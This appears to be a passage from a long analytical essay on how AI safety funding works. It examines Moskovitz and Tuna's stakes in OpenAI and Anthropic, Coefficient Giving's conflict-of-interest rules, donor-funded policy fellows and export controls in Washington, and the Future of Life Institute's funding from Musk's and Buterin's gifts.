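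Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. His influence is hard to judge from outside, because board discussions are private and there is rarely a public record of a director talking a company out of a bad idea. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Some of the people closest to the grant were dissatisfied with the company by the end of 2020, when the Amodeis and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. Moskovitz also fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business. This suggests that one or two safety-minded directors could not hold OpenAI to the course that Open Philanthropy had funded, though the company might have changed faster without Karnofsky on the board.

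### The move to Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and became an observer on its board, which let him attend meetings but not vote. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told *The New York Times* in November 2026.

Unlike the grant to OpenAI, this investment made the couple part-owners, and their personal ties to the company were at least as close. Karnofsky, who co-founded the largest AI safety funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of powerful models. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the company did not announce the hire, which became visible when he updated his LinkedIn page.

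The links extend well beyond one marriage. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Dario Amodei once wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell are members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. It still treats the entanglement as important, even though Transformer has some reason to play it down because Coefficient is its main funder.

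The people who fund AI safety, the people who work on it and the people who run Anthropic have known one another for years, and selling shares does not end those friendships. None of this proves that anyone improperly influenced a grant.

### Where the Anthropic shares went

Mike Levine, a spokesman for the couple, told *The New York Times* that they had transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the non-profit. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and wrote that the non-profit would reinvest the returns.

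Moskovitz and Tuna probably gave away their entire Anthropic stake. The phrase "their Anthropic stake" in Jacobine's repost most naturally means the whole holding, and the stated purpose would make little sense if they had kept a large part. But the spokesman didn't say how many shares they transferred, and outsiders cannot check a transfer to an unnamed recipient.

The present value is easier to estimate. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, when $500 million would have bought about 0.8% of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company closed its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion and then slipped towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, 0.8% is worth about $8 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has issued new shares since early 2025, reducing the percentage that earlier investors hold.

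If the transfer was complete and irrevocable, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer have a personal interest in those shares. They gave up a gain of several billion dollars, which is strong evidence of sincerity. They could not have known in early 2025 how large the gain would be, but they had good reason to expect one.

Moskovitz still has other interests in AI. He chairs Asana, which sells AI features and, by his account, has the two top AI labs as customers. His fortune outside the foundation, which Coacci put at about $10 billion, began with Facebook shares. Any shares he still holds in Facebook's parent company, Meta, are also an AI holding, since Meta trains large models. Unlike Tallinn, who kept his Anthropic shares and stayed off the board, Moskovitz gave his shares away but was still a board observer in October 2025, months after the transfer.

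The institutional interest has moved to the unnamed non-profit. If it still holds $8 billion of Anthropic stock, a 10% fall in the price costs it $800 million, about five times what Coefficient directed to technical AI safety in 2025. How much this matters for AI governance depends on facts that the couple have kept private:

- Who controls the non-profit, and do Moskovitz or Tuna sit on its board?
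- Is it a charity or a 501(c)(4) group?
- Does it pay for AI safety work, and will it sell the shares?

The couple could answer the first two questions by naming the recipient. They may have an innocent reason not to, such as sparing it a flood of applications, but without the name, AI safety groups cannot tell whether their own funding rises and falls with the price of Anthropic shares.

### Whom the conflict-of-interest policy binds

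Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document, applies to "all Coefficient Giving team members". It defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their official duties at Coefficient, and it covers apparent conflicts as well as actual ones. Grant investigators keep lists covering relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others, and must update them at least once a year. Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse, and need approval before they accept outside pay. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they become observers instead, so Coefficient would now hesitate over a board seat like the one Karnofsky took at OpenAI.

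These rules suit conflicts among employees. In December 2025, for example, Berger's wife joined MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and which Coefficient has funded since 2019. Berger discloses her job in a footnote to a letter that presents MATS as one of his organization's successes. The lawyers can largely solve the problem by asking someone else to decide on the next MATS grant.

They cannot do the same with the donors, because no independent reviewer can take the place of the people whose money it is. The summary also does not mention Good Ventures, the board, or anything that Moskovitz and Tuna own. Tuna might count as a team member because she chairs Coefficient, but the summary does not define the term. Even if she does, the policy bans trading in companies on a restricted list but does not address keeping shares in them. Read literally, it would stop a person who already owned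 such shares from selling them.

The rules are also weaker on future employers than on past ones. Investigators must list their former employers, but firms they may join next fall under a general phrase about other interests. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit see safety jobs at big AI companies as comparably useful, and that those jobs can pay millions of dollars a year. A grant officer who hopes to work at Anthropic therefore has a reason to be careful about funding its critics. Karnofsky went on to work there, though nothing suggests that he made any grant with that in mind.

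### When the main donor says no

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several causes that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. These included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, the possible moral standing of digital minds, and groups in the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and was early to worry about AI. Moskovitz explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to the money spent. Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs the rationalist website LessWrong and had lost support, complained that the staff could no longer back work they thought valuable.

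Donors are entitled to choose their causes, and this choice can be explained without a financial conflict of interest. But it shows that Coefficient's staff decide who gets the money only as long as the donors are content with the result, so the staff's expertise gives recipients limited protection. A group that has seen others lose funding for embarrassing the donors has a reason to avoid doing the same, even if nobody asks it to.

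Moskovitz has also become more involved. He told Stratechery that while he ran Asana he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers about AI but had no time to argue his side. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, probably mainly to concentrate on AI. Recipients may benefit from a donor who understands the subject better, but they now also have to satisfy him, and his opinion counts for more than any officer's.

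A funder can also do damage by holding back. As Open Philanthropy described in 2017, when a group depends on one source of money, the funder must either give advice that no other funder is there to balance, or stay silent and leave the group accountable to almost nobody. More funders would ease both problems, and in October 2025 Open Philanthropy published an appeal for others to join it in funding AI safety.

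Coefficient raised $200 million from other donors that year, but this is a weak sign of progress because much of the money may have gone to causes other than AI safety. The joint funds that Tuna mentions deal with lead poisoning and economic growth. Still, other donors can rescue projects that the couple will not support. Coefficient was backing shrimp welfare again by September 2026, when Berger told Smith that being weird is a drawback but that funding unpopular causes is a natural role for philanthropy. In AI safety, much of the new money will probably come from Anthropic's shareholders, which would make recipients less dependent on the couple but more dependent on the company.

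### Do the grants serve Anthropic?

PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says that Coefficient's grants serve Anthropic's interests. Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, makes a similar accusation, although he thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated. He argues that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, which he says is most of its portfolio, and that the groups it funds therefore need Anthropic to succeed. He says these groups spread alarm about AI, which makes Anthropic's models look powerful and raises its share price, and that the gains fund more of the same advocacy.

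His estimate of the stake's value is plausible, but he has not shown that Good Ventures holds it. His conclusion is also too strong. At the end of 2024, before the transfer, Good Ventures had assets of $7.94 billion, 21 times its expenses that year, so its recipients would have survived the collapse of Anthropic. At the rate of giving Coefficient expects for 2026, however, the same sum would last only four years. A milder charge is therefore reasonable. If the shares do support the grants, the field could exist without Anthropic's success, but how fast it can grow depends on that success.

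Berger responds to the general suspicion by saying that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. This addresses personal gain but not an organization's interest in a larger budget, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, who will soon have a great deal of money to give away.

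Many people in AI safety criticize Anthropic harshly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones. This criticism is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's money has silenced the whole field, though it would be stronger evidence if the critics depended on Coefficient's grants.

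Moskovitz's views can explain why campaigners for a pause have had difficulty getting the couple's money, even if he was not protecting an investment. In October 2025, after giving away his Anthropic stake, he told Stratechery that people who want a pause were "a particular subgroup" of effective altruists and that he had not signed their letter. He preferred a slower pace, partly because he expected an AI disaster to provoke a backlash that would hurt both Asana and the labs. A donor with that opinion has no reason to fund a pause campaign, whether or not he owns Anthropic shares. Because the field has one dominant funder, an honest disagreement with him can deprive campaigners of as much funding as a conflict of interest would.

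He has since become blunter. When the company went public, he said, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A slowdown would no longer make him poorer through Anthropic, so he is not arguing against his own financial interest the way Tallinn is in calling for a halt. A slowdown could still cost the unnamed non-profit a great deal of money.

Moskovitz said in the same interview that most of what the funder had tried to do on policy had "gotten nowhere". The exception he volunteered was the US restrictions on exports of AI chips, in which he said "we" were certainly involved. Those restrictions began in 2022, when the couple still owned their Anthropic shares. The restrictions help American developers, including Anthropic, by holding back Chinese ones. Moskovitz supports them because he thinks dangerous AI may arrive soon, and nothing suggests that the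 investment was his motive. But of the policies he has helped to promote, this is the one that fit both his beliefs about safety and his financial interest.

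## Donor-funded policy staff in Washington

One of the people who designed the US restrictions on AI chip exports came to the White House from a research centre funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their grants have also paid for people who work on AI in congressional offices. These people take instructions from government officials, and at least one organization separates them from the donors. Critics who agree on little else think this separation is not enough to make them independent.

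### From a grant to a desk in government

The best-known AI fellowship in Congress comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) incubated. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Donors give money to Horizon.
2. Horizon selects people with technical knowledge and trains them part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online.
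3. Fellows and host offices talk to each other, and a placement goes ahead if both sides want it.
4. Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000.
5. The fellow and the host office decide what the fellow works on.

According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, 100% of fellows remained in policy or public service after their fellowships.

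Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency and the person's employer, often a university, sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. The person must have worked there for at least 90 days. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost of the assignment. A borrowed employee can lead a project and assign work, but cannot rate or discipline federal staff.

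Non-profits can also pay fellows in the House, under an exception to its general ban on outside pay for official work. Press accounts often cite this Act as the reason non-profits can pay fellows in Congress, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) never mentions the Act.

| | Fellow in Congress | University employee on loan to an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Horizon chooses the fellow; the office accepts or declines | The agency, if the university and the employee agree |
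| Who pays | The sponsor | The university, the agency or both |
| Who supervises | The member of Congress or committee | The agency |
| Main ethics rule | No work that benefits the sponsor | No part in matters that financially affect the employee or the university |
| Record | Senate: forms that name the payer. House: none | A written agreement that the agency need not send to the personnel office |

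Congressional ethics rules for fellows work best when the sponsor has an obvious stake in a bill. A House member should not give a fellow any duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The Senate bars fellows from working on any issue in which the company or industry that pays them has an interest, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Horizon sells nothing and takes no policy positions, so its fellows could do almost any work on AI under these rules. A donor to Horizon may own AI shares, but neither rule clearly covers the interests of a sponsor's donors.

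The rules for agencies have the same gap. Cusick (2006), then head of the government's ethics office, reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that staff on loan must follow all the executive branch's standards of conduct. These staff may not take part in a matter in which their home organization has a financial interest. But a university does not have a financial interest in an AI company just because one of its donors owns shares in the company.

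Disclosure of who pays Senate fellows is patchy. POGO checked 442 Senate reports on fellows from 2016 to 2018, and about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's pay. Many fellows filed nothing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and POGO found both required forms for only 30% of them.

Even a complete form may name only the fellowship programme, which does not have to disclose its own donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which adds up tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14.0 million, almost half, came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the totals do not show which donors recommended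 the grants.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarizes his findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were running an inquiry into AI regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

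Critics quoted by Politico feared that the network would draw Congress's attention towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would bind technology companies now. Wei and colleagues describe this kind of agenda-setting. The investigation showed that the fellows had access to the senators who mattered most. It is weaker evidence that they changed anyone's priorities, because offices that already plan to legislate on AI have the most reason to ask for an AI expert. Fellows would therefore cluster in those offices even if they had no effect on them.

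Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that he had run the project independently. Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. He gave examples of fellows' work that had little to do with AI catastrophe, such as checking AI tools for equity and helping to run the government's free Covid test programme. He also pointed out that people who have worked at AI companies sometimes criticise them.

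Horizon's fellows also work for both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic predictions about AI.

Horizon's donor policy blocks donors who ask for a particular law, but a donor who simply wants more people in government who worry about AI can still fund a neutral programme and rely on who applies. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on effective altruism's website, lists the scheme under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but readers of that site are already more likely than most technologists to worry about such risks. Horizon could test for this selection effect by anonymously surveying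 its fellows' beliefs before and after their placements and publishing the results.

### Georgetown, RAND and the White House

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. It received $97 million, almost all its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Government documents the newspaper obtained show that he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

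Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz, covered the cost. Open Philanthropy's grants had paid for the centre where he had worked under the man who hired him. Funding a centre is a less direct form of influence than paying a salary, but it may last longer because a well-funded centre produces many candidates for government jobs.

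Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. His point about whom he answered to matters more than the one about compliance, because the rules do not cover a donor's investments. The newspaper concedes that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

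Matheny now runs RAND, a large research organization that has also received Open Philanthropy grants. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. On 30 October, Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required developers of the most capable models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government.

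Matheny's remark suggests that RAND knew roughly what was coming and when, which few outsiders did. It is weaker evidence of how much RAND contributed, because a chief executive has reason to praise his staff's work in front of them, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting a passage to supplying one paper among dozens. It also doesn't show whether RAND would have given different advice with different donors.

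### Did Moskovitz's shares affect the chip controls?

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and moved to close loopholes a year later. Semafor called Buchanan one of the policy's "key architects". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

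The sequence of these events does not show that they were part of a plan. Open Philanthropy was funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls. The letter is evidence that the company supported the policy, but not that it brought the policy about. The Washington Examiner also writes that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule", but doesn't specify which one. In May 2025 the administration withdrew a later rule, from January 2025, which limited chip exports to much of the world.

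Moskovitz's investment could have mattered only if the grants helped Buchanan reach the White House, Buchanan helped shape the controls, and the investment affected what he wanted. There is reasonable evidence for the first two. Nothing in the documents in the newspaper's account suggests that Buchanan considered the investment, or even knew of it.

The policy also had reasons and supporters unconnected to Anthropic. National security hawks wanted to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese military's hands. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren worked together on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy top chips before foreign customers. Republican Representative Nate Moran is co-sponsoring three export-control bills, according to Irwin's (2026) article *Is a new job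 in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The industry disagreed about what it needed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that American firms do not lack high-end chips.

Some of this support is not fully independent of the donors. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when it drafted the letters and the bill, and his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Horizon says that another fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that a third studied them at the agency that administers them. Horizon's first class of fellows dates from 2022, so the fellows probably did not originate the policy, but they may have helped to keep and extend it.

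The likeliest explanation is that Moskovitz's money gave people who already favoured export controls more expertise and more seats in government. That is real influence, and it would have existed if he had never bought an Anthropic share. To show that his financial interest mattered as well, a critic would need something like this:

- messages from before October 2022 in which Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic raised the company's prospects with CSET or Buchanan;
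- a change in CSET's recommendations after the 2021 investment that similar centres with other funders did not make;
- details in the rules that helped Anthropic but had no security purpose;
- a CSET researcher who lost money or a post after arguing against the controls.

The easiest test is to check whether CSET's publications from 2019 and 2020 recommended strict chip controls. If they did, its researchers cannot have been protecting an investment that nobody had yet made.

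### Cruz, Sacks and the case against the donors

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the National Science Foundation about who was carrying out Biden's executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*).

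Cruz's letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) explains why he suspected that staff on loan had done much of the work on the order. The order called for more than 100 actions, and by April 2024 agencies had completed everything due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Agencies don't have to report such loans to the personnel office, so Congress could not easily find out who was paying the people working on the policy.

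Cruz also believed that the order protected established companies because its reporting duties would discourage new competitors, and he named officials who had come from those companies. Paul Christiano, who was head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, had run a team at OpenAI. Tantum Collins, at the National Security Council, had spent five years at Google DeepMind. The strongest version of the charge is that people with ties to the leading companies and their investors helped write rules that those companies could best afford to follow, while nobody kept a central record of who paid these people. That could amount to regulatory capture even if nobody broke a law.

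The point about secrecy is the best supported, since the Office of Personnel Management confirms on its website that agencies no longer submit their loan agreements to it. The numbers are less persuasive. Existing employees could have done the work, as Cruz acknowledges in his letter when he lists the ways an agency might have coped. He describes loans as a source of talent "at no cost", but he also notes that the science foundation wanted money from Congress to help support 1,630 of them, which is far too many to be mostly AI policy staff.

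Cruz relied on a *New York Post* article for his claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of officials at the National Security Council and two departments. He grouped Moskovitz with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had funded White House science staff, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. But Moskovitz does not run an AI company, and most of the groups he funds want more restraints on such companies. His best-documented link to an AI company was his stake in Anthropic, which Cruz's letter does not mention.

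David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge about public opinion in November 2025, when he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion of donors' money to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a pause, and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

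Sacks's strongest point concerns the number of apparently separate voices. A senator might hear the same warning from a think tank, a university centre, a campaign group and a fellow in her own office, and count four independent opinions. If one donor supports all four, she has learned less than she thinks, even if everyone involved is sincere.

His claim about public opinion is much harder to defend. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, so the gap can't be attributed to American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

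That reply has since become less convincing. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. By then Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were giving loud warnings themselves, and Trump officials were publicly denouncing effective altruism, which may have drawn more attention to its ideas than any grant could.

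The dispute has also become more partisan. *The $43 Billion Machine*, the conservative Bull Moose Project's summary of its own research, describes the fellowships as a way to embed allies across the government and notes that all of Moskovitz's $135 million in political donations went to Democrats. But more of Horizon's congressional fellows have worked for Republicans than for Democrats, which is more consistent with an effort to make both parties take AI risk seriously. Critics may still dislike that effort.

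### Why offices accept the help

Congress has very few AI experts of its own. Irwin found that in October 2026 no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, and most staff who handle it also cover several other subjects. House offices lost 3,040 staff from 1979 to 2015, according to Brookings Institution figures that POGO cites. Agencies are short of people too. In a 2024 law review article, Ho, Martin and O’Connell describe a federal "personnel crisis of staggering proportions" and present staff loans as one way agencies cope with it.

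An office that turns down a donor-funded fellow may not find a neutral expert instead, and may have to ask the companies how their own technology works. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro reports, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. The comparison somewhat understates Horizon's influence, because its fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

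Industry has paid for congressional fellows for decades, sometimes with a far more direct interest in their work. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes several cases. An engineers' association paid Peter Winokur $120,000 a year while he worked in Senator Harry Reid's office for almost four years, much of that time on an energy bill. The contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory paid $168,000 a year for a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office while Alexander was winning the national laboratories an exemption from a law on technology spending. Neither sponsor was an AI company, but both cases show that Congress tolerated such conflicts long before Open Philanthropy became interested in AI.

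That history is a reason to apply the same rules to everyone, including Horizon. Tim Stretton of POGO told the Washington Examiner that it is a conflict of interest for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. POGO also places fellows in Congress. It publishes each fellow's stipend and supervising office, and discusses only employment matters with them during the placement. It wants the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules, both chambers to put disclosure forms online, and former fellows to wait a year before lobbying the offices where they served. Horizon's forms would also have to name the programme's main donors to be useful.

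Congress could also pay for its own experts. Congressional offices do not usually create fellowships themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices*, but Moran, one of the 435 representatives, is now recruiting an AI fellow directly to his personal staff.

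## Gifts from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against building AI that people cannot control. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Two other technology founders paid for much of its growth. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, funded its first research grants and later started an AI company that the institute now criticizes. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, donated a fortune in cryptocurrency and has no role in running the institute.

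### Musk's $10 million for research

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the institute, which was then less than a year old. The institute held an open competition and that July awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, with part of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Some studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, how a system could explain its decisions, or how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. In 2018 the institute gave about $2 million to ten more teams in a second round.

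The institute calls this the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. It gave university researchers a reason to work on a subject that many of their colleagues dismissed. Its effect is harder to establish, because OpenAI and DeepMind began hiring safety researchers at about the same time and would presumably have done so anyway.

Musk's money seems to have arrived in instalments. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, shows contributions from all donors of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in every year from 2015 to 2019, for a total of $12.8 million. In 2020 contributions fell below $500,000, and the institute paid none of its officers. A donor who gives year by year can end a programme by not giving again, so the recipient has to keep him interested.

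### What Buterin's coins were worth

Buterin had been given the coins he donated. The anonymous founder of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, said he gave Buterin half of all the coins in August 2020, Fortune (2021) reported. When the price rose sharply the following spring, Buterin gave large amounts to charity, including a Covid relief fund in India and the institute. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles non-profits, puts the institute's share at $665.8 million.

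That figure is the number of coins multiplied by the market price, which a large seller cannot expect to get because each sale pushes the price down. Fortune doubted at the time how much of the Indian gift anyone could turn into cash, but the institute did better than those doubts suggested. It reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which implies that the coins brought in about $540 million, or 81 cents per dollar of nominal value. This is a rough estimate because the loss may include other assets, and the institute may not have sold every coin by December.

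| Year | Contributions received | Total spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

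Almost all of the fortune left the institute's accounts in 2022, through $372.7 million in grants to other charities and $150.8 million in investment losses. Much of the grant money went to organizations that the institute had set up. The *Future of Life Institute* entry in Kindora, a database for people seeking grants, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora lists both grants under 2025, but they probably date from 2022. Cause IQ, a similar database, gives 2022 as the Future of Life Foundation's founding year, and Siviq shows that Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of that year, nearly all of it in securities.

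Those two grants account for only half of the $372.7 million. The institute's full tax return for 2022 should list the other recipients, so they are not secret, but a reader would not learn about them from the short summaries on its website.

Some of the money that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021 and moved to a related foundation, Lightcone, has since come back. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from Lightcone, and the auditors note that one donor supplied 99% of the year's revenue. The institute is mostly drawing on the 2021 money, although the 99% figure alone might suggest that it depends on an outside patron.

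### Why a lump sum frees the recipient

Buterin cannot cut the institute's funding the way Good Ventures cut funding to several of its grantees in 2024, because he has no next grant to withhold. He could still publicly criticize a policy he disliked. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes his contribution as unconditional and states that he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making".

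A lump sum frees the recipient from needing another gift only if it is large compared with what the recipient spends. The coins Buterin donated brought in more than a thousand times the institute's 2020 spending. If the money had lasted only eighteen months, the institute's staff would soon have been thinking about a second gift.

What the recipient holds afterwards also matters. The institute no longer had a financial stake in the price of Shiba Inu once it sold the coins. Lightcone's securities may well include shares in large technology companies, as most broad funds do, but a fall in any one of them would do limited harm.

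The institute can't keep this freedom indefinitely at its current rate of spending. Only $85,000 of its 2024 income came from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of its *Finances* page, so Lightcone probably supplied most of the other $21 million. If so, Lightcone paid out about $66 million over two years, which would leave about $81 million of its 2022 assets before investment returns and other transfers, or less than two years of support at the 2025 level. The institute's other related organizations may hold more, but the institute will eventually have to raise money again or shrink.

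### To whom does the institute answer?

The Future of Life Institute is accountable mostly to its own board. In 2024 its five directors were the same people who had founded it ten years earlier. It has no customers and no members who could vote the directors out. Its auditors state that it did no fundraising in 2025, and fundraising forces charities to persuade outsiders that their work is useful.

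The institute's executive director, Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board, so Lightcone does not provide an outside check either. In 2025 the institute paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Kindora also lists grants of about $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded. The institute has a conflict-of-interest policy, and a charity can legally pay directors who work for it. Still, if the institute had to ask a donor for money every year, that donor would probably want to know who approved these payments.

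Tallinn's position is more awkward because he is a director of the institute and owns Anthropic shares probably worth billions, while the institute refuses donations from Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and any other AI company. On an earlier version of its *Finances* page, the institute said that donors do not influence its positions, with Tallinn as an exception. On the current page, it explains instead that he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict rules as the others.

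Tallinn's shares in Anthropic have not stopped the institute from criticizing the company. In November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Tegmark also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter timed for Anthropic's stock market listing, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors. The timing suggests that the institute was not protecting Tallinn's investment.

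Buterin's gift made Tegmark and his colleagues at the institute independent of nearly everyone, including Buterin. Regulators can act if directors enrich themselves improperly, but it is not their role to judge whether a campaign is wise.

### The pause letter and the EU AI Act

The institute's best-known work, an open letter of 22 March 2023, cost very little. In it, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

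No leading developer paused as the letter asked, but the letter did get attention. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded with an open letter of their own. They thought parts of the institute's letter were alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they called for a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November. The institute should not be credited with the summit, since ChatGPT had already made AI a subject for heads of government, but the reply shows that people drafting an important law felt they had to answer the letter.

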